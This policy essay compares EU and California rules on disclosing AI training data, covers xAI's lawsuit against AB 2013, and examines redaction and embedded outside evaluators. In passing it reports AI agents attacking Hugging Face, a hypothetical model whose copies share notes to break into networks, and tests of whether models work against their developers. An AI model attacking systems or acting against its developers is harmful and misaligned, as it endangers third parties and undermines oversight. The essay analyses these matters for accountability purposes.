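A public dataset counts as "large" if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its type, so a provider never has to name more than 33 text datasets. Snapshots of Common Crawl, a free archive of the web, count as public datasets. A provider that gets a newspaper's articles from Common Crawl names only Common Crawl, but one that collects the same articles with its own crawler may have to list the newspaper's domain.

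Small and medium-sized firms list the top 5% of domain names or 1,000 names, whichever is fewer. If a small firm and a large company each collected pages from 2 million sites, the small firm would list 1,000 names and the large company 200,000. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from unlisted sites.

The Commission says it varies the level of detail to protect trade secrets. It asks for specifics only where people need them to exercise their rights, and does not ask for the exact mix of sources or how providers select data to make a model more capable. It requires the least detail about licensed data because the rightsholders signed the contracts and already know about them. This reasoning holds for a newspaper that licensed its own archive, but less well for a freelance photographer whose agency signed on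 her behalf. The limited detail also doesn't help outsiders worried about competition, because an exclusive licence of the kind Bommasani and colleagues describe would appear only as a ticked box.

One field could help developers discover that a competitor has distilled their model, because it requires providers to name any marketed model whose outputs they used for training. The European Commission expects this to make the market more open and competitive.

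### California's twelve topics

California's AB 2013 requires developers to post documentation on their websites but does not prescribe a template. The documentation must include a "high-level summary" of their datasets and cover twelve topics. Four concern the data's origins: its sources or owners, whether the developer bought or licensed it, when it was collected, and when the developer first used it. Five concern its contents: the number of data points, their types, and whether they include protected intellectual property, personal information or aggregate consumer information. The last three are how the data serves the system's purpose, how the developer cleaned or processed it, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

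The law covers generative AI systems available to Californians and released since the start of 2022, except those used only for security, aircraft operation or federal defence. It allows general ranges for the number of data points but does not define "high-level summary". xAI questioned in its complaint whether a summary had to include details such as "state and federal court websites" or the "Library of Congress", according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*.

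### One invented dataset on both forms

Suppose a large developer trains a chat model that is particularly good at law. Its training data comes to 500 billion tokens:

- 300 billion from a Common Crawl snapshot
- 120 billion that it collected itself from 50,000 websites
- 50 billion licensed from a legal publisher
- 20 billion of court briefs, bought from a data broker in a deal nobody has reported
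- 10 billion of practice questions, written by an unreleased model of its own

Its engineers have also found that the model reasons best when they train it on the briefs four times and leave out judgments shorter than 800 words.

| Fact | EU summary | California summary | Use to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 billion tokens | "1 billion to 10 trillion" | A figure or a general range | Almost none |
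| Common Crawl | Name and link | Named as a source | None, since rivals know it well |
| Own crawl | 5,000 domain names, dates | Sources in some detail, dates | Moderate, as it may reveal sites the rival missed |
| Publisher's licence | "Yes", text | That it licensed data, perhaps the publisher's name | Small, larger with the name |
| Court briefs | A general description | That it bought data, perhaps the broker's name | A useful hint, more with the name |
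| Practice questions | That its own model wrote them, with some information about that model | That it used synthetic data | Small |
| Repeating briefs, dropping short judgments | Nothing | Perhaps that it filtered the data | Little or none |

The list of domain names required by the EU would help a rival most, because the rival could crawl the same sites. But the list ranks sites by how much text the developer took from them, not by how much they improved the model. A small archive of excellent tribunal decisions might rank 9,000th, too low to be disclosed, while a huge and nearly useless forum appeared near the top. The rival would also have to work out how to use the text it collected.

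California's summary could reveal less or more than the EU's, depending on what "high-level" means. If the developer can give one range for the whole collection, a rival learns little. If it must give a figure for each dataset, the rival can calculate the mix that the EU template avoids asking for (4% briefs and 10% licensed text). California also asks for the date of first use, which could show a rival when the developer began a new line of work.

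### What xAI said its rivals would gain

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before AB 2013 took effect. In January it asked for a preliminary injunction, an order suspending a law's enforcement while a case continues.

Under California law, information is a trade secret if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner has tried to keep it secret. The federal test is much the same. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC's Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), X.AI claimed trade secrets in the sources and sizes of its datasets and in its methods for cleaning and refining them.

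xAI had a strong case on secrecy. Its employees sign confidentiality agreements and can access only the datasets they need, for only as long as they need them. The company also sends out security alerts and runs simulated breaches.

To show that the information was valuable, xAI argued that rivals who knew its sources would immediately acquire the ones they lacked. It also said that its cleaning methods would reveal which data it thought worked best, and that the size of its datasets would help rivals find gaps in their own. The size argument is the weakest unless the figures are broken down by source, because rivals can't use a total to work out which data they are missing.

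xAI used legal data to illustrate why sources matter. It wrote that many developers might use court websites, while others might find distinct material in "less obvious sources, such as Justia or the Government Publishing Office". But Justia is a popular free legal website that any company building a legal model would probably find within days. xAI's other example, a collection of briefs that a developer assembled itself, is much stronger because a rival could not simply download it.

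A combination of public sources can also be a trade secret if it is new and valuable, as a federal court in California held in *O2 Micro v. Monolithic Power Systems* (2006), which xAI cited. This matters for AI because much training data is public. In the invented dataset, the use of Common Crawl would not be a trade secret because so many developers use it, but the discovery about repeating briefs could well be one. Neither law clearly requires the developer to publish that discovery.

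xAI also pointed out that courts had issued orders protecting AI training data in other lawsuits. That is weak support, since judges often grant such orders so that the parties can exchange documents, without deciding whether each document contains a trade secret.

### Why the judge refused an injunction

Judge Jesus Bernal refused the injunction on 4 March 2026. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), he first rejected the state's argument that xAI had no right to sue. The company faced a real risk of enforcement, because it had published a short disclosure the day after suing and clearly did not want to reveal more, and California would not rule out acting against it. But xAI also had to show that it was likely to win, and it did not do so for any of its three claims.

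The takings claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the government to take private property for public use without compensation. xAI argued that the value of a secret lies in the right to exclude others from it, so forced publication takes the property itself. The Supreme Court accepted in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets can be property for this purpose. But it also held that a company which hands over data knowing that the government may disclose it generally cannot call the disclosure a taking. xAI's claim is therefore weaker for models it trained after AB 2013 became law in September 2024 than for earlier ones.

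Bernal did not reach that point, because xAI had not shown that it had a trade secret. Courts in the region require a company to identify its secret precisely enough to separate it from general knowledge in the field. xAI conceded in its complaint that "many AI companies will have overlap in the datasets they use", and did not allege that its datasets were unique or unusually large or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's criticism of xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

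A company could try to prove in court that a particular mixture or method deserves protection. It might object that describing a secret in a public lawsuit would destroy its secrecy, but courts can accept sealed evidence, as xAI's own examples of protective orders suggest.

xAI came closer to winning on free speech. Its argument was that AB 2013 forces it to speak, and that courts should apply strict scrutiny, a test few laws survive. Bernal agreed that laws requiring companies to give information directly to the public usually face that test, but with an exception for commercial speech. He thought AB 2013 probably fell within the exception because it helps people compare products they might use.

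To regulate commercial speech of this kind, the state must show that its law directly advances a substantial interest and is no more extensive than necessary. xAI argued that consumers care about how well a model performs and could learn nothing useful from its training data. Bernal thought this "strained credulity", but he had too little evidence to decide whether the law was more extensive than necessary. MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026) quotes his finding that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility of prevailing", but not a likelihood.

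The free-speech claim could do more damage to reporting templates than the trade-secret claim, which can protect only facts that qualify as trade secrets. A company that wins on free speech might avoid publishing even facts that would be useless to a rival.

xAI argued that the law is vague because it does not define "dataset" or "data point" and its list of topics is not exhaustive. Bernal noted that the company used "dataset" throughout its own complaint without apparent difficulty, and that an incomplete list can still give fair warning. He did not decide whether a developer that builds another company's model into its product must describe that model's training data, because xAI had not alleged that it had such a product. The answer would matter to the maker of the invented travel agent, who does not know what data its rented model was trained on.

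The court's refusal of an injunction did not settle whether AB 2013 is constitutional or whether xAI has trade secrets in its data. It also left developers without a clear standard for how much detail to publish. xAI said its December disclosure revealed no secrets. If California accepts equally brief disclosures from all developers, the law will burden them very little, but readers may not learn much.

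### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, in March 2026. CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) records that the company filed its opening brief on 15 May and that California's response was due on 15 July. CAIDP, which campaigns for AI regulation and supports the law, expected a decision later in the year. An August copy of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) still listed the briefing as ongoing.

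The Knight Institute usually defends free speech, but it supports California here. It argues in its brief that courts should apply a relaxed test to laws that require accurate information about commercial products, as long as the laws don't unduly burden the company's speech. The Open Markets Institute (2026), which campaigns against monopolies, joined another brief supporting the state.

### Five published summaries

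Few developers had completed the EU template by January 2026. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, a Mozilla-funded study, used search engines, company websites and model pages to look for summaries. They found four summaries and a fifth document, for Microsoft's Phi-4, that resembled the template but was not presented as an EU summary.

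The assessment divided the template into 242 checks, such as whether a provider gives its name and, separately, its contact details. Each check was scored 0, 0.5 or 1, and more important checks carried more weight. The transparency score covered clarity, completeness, consistency and correctness, while the usefulness score covered accessibility and comprehension.

| Model | Developer | Transparency | Usefulness |
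|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | 92.9% (A) | 97.1% (A+) |
| Bielik v3 11B | SpeakLeash, an open collaboration | 88.0% (B+) | 71.1% (C+) |
| Bria 3.2 | Bria AI | 87.0% (B+) | 94.7% (A) |
| SmolLM3-3B | Hugging Face | 82.5% (B+) | 86.0% (B+) |
| Phi-4 | Microsoft | 33.3% (D) | 24.5% (F) |

Only the Phi-4 document failed. It had no section on user data, and its answer to a question about training on public data was "Microsoft follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information". But Microsoft released Phi-4 in December 2024, and models on the EU market before August 2025 do not need a summary until August 2027, so the document may not have been meant as one.

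The smaller differences are less reliable. Blankvoort and colleagues describe the overall score as the average of the section scores, but the published figures do not match this. Averaging the usefulness scores by section gives SmolLM3 about 70% and Bielik about 83%, which reverses their order. Phi-4 still comes last, with about 30%.

A summary can also earn a high grade while disclosing very little. Bria trained its model only on licensed data, so the template required it to say almost nothing about where that data came from. The scores also cannot show that a summary is true, because the evaluators graded the documents and did not audit the training data.

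The study is still good evidence that small teams can complete the summaries. An open collaboration, a Swiss research initiative and two companies much smaller than Google all produced acceptable summaries, whose faults were mostly easy to fix. SmolLM3's summary, for instance, had information about synthetic data in the wrong field. However, the researchers did not record how many hours the work took or count developers that tried and gave up. Only the Swiss team responded when the researchers asked to discuss their findings. It thought the scoring framework could help other small and open developers fill in the template.

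It is much weaker evidence that a leading commercial developer would lose nothing. As with IBM's high transparency score, the developers had less to protect than the leading laboratories, and nobody checked whether a rival used what they published. The summaries also barely tested the most sensitive field. Judging by which checks applied, Hugging Face and the Swiss team reported no web crawling of their own. Bielik's developers seem to have been the only ones to have had to describe a crawl in detail, and that section got their lowest usefulness score, 51%.

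OpenAI, Google and xAI, the companies with the most to lose, still had no EU summaries in March, the same researchers wrote in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026). Google and OpenAI had told the news site Euractiv in January that they were working to understand the requirements. The researchers suspected that the companies were taking advantage of a gap in the law, because the duty began in August 2025 but the Commission could not enforce it for another year.

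Hattingh, of the Institute for Law & AI, notes that OpenAI and Anthropic published summaries for California. The law firm Jones Walker thinks they did so "without apparent difficulty". Evidently they can describe their data in general terms without serious damage, or at least they preferred that to a fight with the state. But California let them choose how general to be, so their summaries don't show that publishing a list of thousands of domain names would be equally harmless.

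### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand corrections and impose fines for missing or inadequate summaries. The maximum fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is €15 million for any company with turnover below €500 million, and that could be more than a start-up earns in a year. The template's relief for small firms does not lower this maximum, though the AI Office can fine them less.

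The Mozilla-funded study covers only the period before enforcement, so it cannot show whether the threat of fines changed anyone's behaviour. It does suggest problems the AI Office should look for. For example, Bielik's summary referred readers to other documents for its list of public datasets, and it would be useless if those documents disappeared. The AI Office will not check whether a provider used a particular book or song, so a rightsholder who suspects an omission may still need to ask the provider or go to court.

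Blankvoort and colleagues also recommend a central website for all the summaries, since even people looking for them full time could easily miss one. The website would add almost no burden for developers and reveal no secrets they had not already published.

### Images, sound and scientific data

The template handles images and sound better than a form designed around text might. Providers report the number of images and the hours of audio and video, using three size ranges for each. The examples of content include logos, podcasts and video games. Bria's summary shows that the form can work for an image generator, although Bria's reliance on licensed data made this an easy case.

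Domain names are less helpful for describing pictures and recordings. A news publisher usually has its own website, so it can look for its domain on the list. A musician whose songs are on a large video platform would find only the platform's domain, which covers millions of other people's work. The voluntary option of asking the provider also works by domain, so it may not help the musician either.

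Developers of image generators often use another AI model to write detailed captions for their training pictures, and these captions can strongly affect how well the finished model follows instructions. The template does not treat the captions as synthetic data, a generous exception that lets developers leave them undisclosed. This protects a useful technique, but it also hides the fact that the image generator was trained on another model's descriptions.

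For scientific data, providers tick "other" and name their own unit, such as protein sequences. The template has no size ranges for this category, so they must give an approximate size. A protein model's developer could have to reveal more about the size of its data than a chat model's developer, even though the protein developer may be a much smaller company whose main advantage is its data. The Commission could fix this by letting providers choose a range around their figure, such as 10 million to 1 billion sequences.

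The larger problem is that the template mainly serves people with copyright or privacy claims, which protein sequences rarely raise. As with the Model Documentation Form, a developer can complete the template without saying whether it removed sequences from dangerous viruses. CAIDP argues that removing such data is probably the best way to keep a model from helping with biological weapons, and that nobody can check the removal without transparency. The EU template covers the removal of illegal content, but a virus sequence may be legal. California's question about data cleaning could cover the removal of virus sequences if the developer chose to give that much detail. A module for biological models should include a direct question about whether the developer removed hazardous sequences. A rival would learn very little from the answer about how to design a better protein.

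## Published, confidential and redacted versions of a report

Some answers on a reporting template could save a rival months of work, while others would help it very little. The main remedy is tiered disclosure, which gives different readers different versions of the same report. This already happens with the figures for training computation on the EU form.

### One secret and four kinds of reader

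Suppose a developer tests whether its model can break into simulated company networks. With ordinary tools, the model gets into 5 of 20. The developer then writes a scaffold that runs many copies of the model at once and lets them share notes, and the model gets into 14. A rival could use the scaffold's design to improve its own agents, and a criminal could use it in real attacks. But anyone judging the test needs to know how the scaffold works, because a better one might have got the model into 18.

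| Channel | Who sees the method | What binds them | How it could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Everyone, including rivals and attackers | Almost nothing | It is already public |
| Filing with a regulator | Officials working on the case | Confidentiality law, the agency's security rules | Hacking, sharing with other agencies, officials who later join a rival |
| Transfer to a firm building on the model | The customer's engineers | A contract and, in the EU, the AI Act | Many copies in many firms, some of which build models themselves |
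| Inspection by an outside evaluator | A few named researchers | A non-disclosure agreement, rules on site | The researchers' next client or employer, a careless detail in their report |

These readers need different amounts of detail. The public should learn that a custom scaffold raised the result from 5 to 14, and roughly how long the engineers worked on it. A firm building a product needs a warning that copies of the model are much better at attacks when they share notes, but it doesn't need the code. A regulator can often manage with a written description. An evaluator needs the most detail, because they have to run the scaffold and try to improve it, but they may be working for a rival next year.

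### What officials can ask for in the EU

The EU documentation form has no field for elicitation. For the most powerful models, a description of the scaffold would belong in the separate report on systemic risk that goes to the AI Office. The office can also request additional information it needs for its tasks. National authorities that need information from a provider must ask the AI Office to request it for them.

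The transparency chapter on the Future of Life Institute's site explains that, under Article 78 of the AI Act, everyone who receives information from the form must keep it confidential, including any trade secrets, and protect it with adequate cybersecurity. This applies to both officials and downstream providers, so a customer that posted a provider's answers online would risk breaching the Act as well as its contract.

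Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticises this arrangement, arguing that regulators have to show that disclosure is "strictly necessary", a standard the Act does not define, while a company can claim a trade secret with little proof. The article appeared in July 2025, before the duties for general-purpose models began, so for these models its criticism is a prediction rather than a record of the AI Office's experience.

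Under the code, the prediction seems more likely to come true for customers than for the AI Office. Signatories promise to give the office what it properly requests, with no exception for trade secrets. But when a downstream provider asks for extra information about a model's capabilities, a signatory may withhold trade secrets, and the code doesn't require it to justify its claim that they are secrets. The developer in the example could tell a customer that its model got into 14 networks and refuse to explain how.

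The Act protects source code more strongly. Under Article 74, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, authorities can see a high-risk system's code only if they need it to check compliance, and only after tests and audits based on the provider's documents have failed to settle the matter. The same order would suit an elicitation method. An official could read the written description first and ask for the scaffold itself only if serious doubt remained.

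### What California lets a developer remove

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lets a frontier developer redact the documents it publishes under the act when necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and keep the unredacted information for five years.

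These rules are sensible, but a developer can avoid them fairly easily. The public report only has to summarise the risk assessment and its results. If the summary never mentions the scaffold, the developer has arguably redacted nothing and so has nothing to explain. A reader would see "the model got into 14 of 20 networks" and have no sign that anything was left out. A list of required fields would prevent this, because the developer would have to fill in the elicitation field or mark it as withheld.

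The act also doesn't say who may inspect the unredacted text during those five years. The attorney general could probably obtain it in a lawsuit, but usually only after something has gone wrong. New York's bill had a better design before the final law was signed. ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025) describes a redacted safety protocol for the public and an unredacted one for state officials who asked. The law firm also warned its Californian readers that excessive redaction could defeat the purpose of their disclosures.

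Large developers also send California's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Only staff with a specific need to know may read them. According to the law firm Goodwin (2025), developers may redact these summaries too. That reading is doubtful because the redaction clause refers to documents a developer "publishes". If Goodwin is right, a developer could withhold the same passage from both the public and the state.

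Incident reports, summaries of internal risk and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from California's public-records law, so a journalist can't use a records request to get even their harmless parts. The Legislature justified this limit on public access by saying that disclosure could endanger public safety and the response to an incident. It didn't mention trade secrets, but officials must "strongly consider" them before passing an incident report to the governor, the Legislature or another agency. From 2027 the public will get a yearly report with anonymised totals. There are so few frontier developers that officials may have to make the totals very vague to hide which company had which incident.

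### The dispute over embedded evaluators

The EU's confidentiality rules and California's redaction clause don't settle what an outside evaluator may publish, so the company and the evaluator negotiate it. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring in embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Within days, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence".

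Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two unnamed people as saying that, on 5 October, both companies were still negotiating for strict editorial control because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

Anthropic replied that this account did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models worked. Their inexperience is a good reason for Anthropic to comment on drafts but a weak reason for it to have a veto, because a firm that misunderstands a model can correct the mistake once somebody points it out.

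OpenAI replied that it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said it normally redacted confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. This concession is limited, because a company can still remove a report's most important paragraph without approving or rejecting the rest. Reuters also saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

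OpenAI had asked for more control in the past. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it said that testers needed prior approval to publish the results of pre-release tests, and that it had the final say over what went into its system cards. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve METR's post. A legal team has an obvious role in protecting secrets, but it is harder to see why a communications team needs to approve a safety evaluation.

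The companies reasonably fear leaks to rivals, because an embedded evaluator might see training code or plans that no public report would contain. Reuters describes two safeguards under discussion. Company employees could watch the evaluators work, and evaluators could be barred from working at two companies at once.

Staff may speak less freely with a colleague watching. Exclusivity would prevent some of the few people who can do this work from evaluating other companies. It would also make each evaluator more dependent on a single company and less able to notice that one laboratory's safeguards are much weaker than another's. Large accounting firms audit competing companies by using separate teams and restricting what they share. AI evaluators could do the same, though a small non-profit may not have enough staff for two teams.

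In September, evaluators published their minimum conditions in an open letter that more than 200 researchers have signed, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. They ask for independent control of their findings, broad access to the laboratories and protection from retaliation. Access matters as much as editorial control, because a company can let an evaluator publish everything it sees and still show it very little. Companies also choose their evaluators. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a lopsided relationship with potential conflicts of interest and no uniform rules.

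Evaluators also depend on employees for information. In October OpenAI dismissed three people for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said publicly that they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. California's whistleblower rules would offer them limited help. The rules protect employees who work on serious safety risks when they report a grave danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues, but not when they report it to outside evaluators.

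On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI, objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can often approve the members of a team and choose which staff they interview. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work and the choice of assessors but thinks their access falls far short of an employee's. He adds that Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which are the models the public knows least about.

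### What OpenAI removed from the Hugging Face report

An earlier investigation shows what redaction looks like in practice. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They were free to describe the general scope and terms of their work, and OpenAI could redact any other information that was not public. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, mark several redactions made to protect intellectual property:

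| What OpenAI withheld | What readers got | Likely loss to readers |
|---|---|---|
| Some figures on the amount of data | A general description | Small |
| All but 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning | Paraphrases in curly brackets | Moderate, since exact wording matters when judging motives |
| Part of one agent's name | The substitute "[big]" | Almost none |
| Some context on how the main model was trained and used | A note that OpenAI had removed it | Possibly large |

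The private version contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI has a commercial reason to limit how many are published, because of the risk of distillation. But a limit of 30 seems arbitrary, and whether another 70 would help a rival much depends more on their content than their number.

On the cover, the authors state that apart from the redactions noted in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. Under the agreement, if OpenAI had cut something important and the two sides had failed to agree on how to describe the cut, the statement would have had to indicate this. Readers would at least have known that a gap existed.

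However, the statement covers only the authors' conclusions, and OpenAI had a large say in what topics those could address. The two sides agreed on seven questions, one of which OpenAI had added. The questions did not cover how the behaviour arose during training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The missing context about training may have had little bearing on the seven questions, but it may still be what another researcher most wanted to know. To their credit, Wijk and colleagues list these limits, so readers can see what the investigation did not cover.

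The authors also admit that they worried a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident, and that this affected their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction. Redaction marks cannot show this kind of pressure. The authors changed the structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the work, though it accepted about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

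Disclosing this was honest, but readers can't correct for it because they don't know which sentences would have been harsher. The worry is reasonable as long as access is voluntary. If a law required an outside investigation after every serious incident, the authors would have had much less reason to worry about whether OpenAI would invite them again.

### When the secret is the evidence

Tiered disclosure works best when the secret details and the evidence of risk are different facts, but often they are the same. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what laboratories consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions.

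Without the design of the invented scaffold, for example, a reader cannot tell whether 14 networks is close to the model's limit. The problem is worse when a report assesses whether a model might work against its developer. Apollo plans to test the claim that OpenAI's training did not reward such behaviour. The natural evidence is what the training did reward, which a rival would also want to know. A company could redact such a report for honest commercial reasons and leave the public with a conclusion but no evidence for it.

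Confidential reporting is still useful despite the overlap, because an official or evaluator can read the evidence. But the public has to trust their interpretation of it, so the rules should help people decide how much trust is reasonable.

The simplest such rule requires the developer to give a reason for each redaction. Readers learn almost nothing from "Redacted for IP". A more useful entry might read, "We have withheld the design of the scaffold, which raised the result from 5 networks to 14, because competitors could use it in commercial agents." Readers would learn what kind of information is missing and how much it affects the result, while a rival would learn only that a good scaffold exists. But nobody outside the developer can check the stated reason.

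A redaction log would list each cut with its length, the reason for it and the conclusion it affects. In American courts, a party that withholds documents as legally privileged must similarly describe them well enough for the other side to object. A log would show if a company claimed trade secrets for 60 passages when its competitors claimed them for 5. It would be less useful if the company never showed the evaluator the material, or kept an awkward question out of the evaluation's scope. The log therefore needs a second part, in which the evaluator lists what it asked for and did not get.

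The Hugging Face investigation gives some evidence that such a record can change a company's behaviour. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit, but when the researchers noted in their drafts that the data were incomplete, it invited them back twice and eventually provided a much fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI may have wanted a thorough investigation anyway, but the prospect of a published report listing the gaps gave it another reason to provide more data.

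Apollo's agreement goes further. As Mowshowitz quotes it, OpenAI may request the redaction of confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and how far readers can still assess those conclusions. This permission to explain is probably the most useful part of the agreement, because it lets Apollo write "our main evidence for this claim is missing from the public version".

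STREAM allows attestation for details that must stay secret. This would suit the scaffold, because readers who trusted the attesting institute would have less need to see the scaffold's design. But the institute would have to be free to report an unfavourable result, or its silence would be hard to interpret.

Apollo's agreement uses the same word differently. Apollo can publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if it can establish the finding independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. This guards against errors and gossip, but it also lets a company refuse to confirm an employee's remark because it is inconvenient. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can still say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

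An appeal would do more than any of these, because the company would no longer make the final decision. A neutral person would read the disputed passage and decide whether its commercial value outweighs its importance to the public. Judges already do this when they inspect contested documents in private. For AI reports, the person would need technical knowledge and no financial tie to either side. They would also have to decide within days, since a ruling two months after a model's release is of little use to the model's customers. In the EU, the AI Office could do this for models it supervises, as it can already obtain the confidential version.

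An arbitrator who reads two disputed pages poses a far smaller risk of a leak than the embedded team that has already read everything, though companies will object that any additional reader adds some risk. Disputes would also become rarer once both sides could predict the arbitrator's rulings. None of the published terms for OpenAI's pilots seem to include an appeal to an arbitrator, so for now an evaluator that disagrees with a redaction can complain in its report or leave.

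### A test with secret questions

All these remedies assume that readers know what the developer had to report, which they can't know under the American government's testing framework. In June 2026, President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a voluntary process in which developers give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release (Executive Order 14409). According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the White House then said it would keep the framework secret.

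Readers of a redacted report can still see the questions whose answers are blacked out. If a company announces that its model has completed the federal review, by contrast, the public does not know which abilities the government tested, what result would have been too dangerous or whether anyone looked at the safeguards. Two models that completed the review may have faced different tests.

De Mooy, a policy consultant, accepts that some technical details should stay classified. She points to export controls, where the government has long published the thresholds at which a product needs review, such as the length of an encryption key, while keeping its assessment methods secret. For AI, it could publish the kinds of capability that trigger a review. She also wants yearly figures on how many models the government reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided.

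De Mooy proposes that a developer get written reasons for any restriction, with narrow redactions for national security, and be able to appeal to another government authority. A developer that doesn't know why it failed can't fix its model or show that officials made a mistake.

Secrecy of this kind can also harm competition. About 100 organisations had approved access to restricted models in August, and De Mooy found no published criteria for joining them. A small security firm left off the list would not know whether it had failed a test, applied too late or lacked contacts in Washington. Unlike confidential answers, which protect developers from their rivals, confidential entry rules mostly protect the firms that already have access.

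The non-profit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the framework and reached an agreement with the administration in September. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director has since declined to produce key documents.

The government could release a blank version of whatever form developers complete. This would not expose the developers' secrets, which are in the answers. A few questions might reveal which attacks officials fear most, and the government could replace those with a general heading such as "cyber capability, classified test". Customers would then know at least which subjects a completed review had covered.
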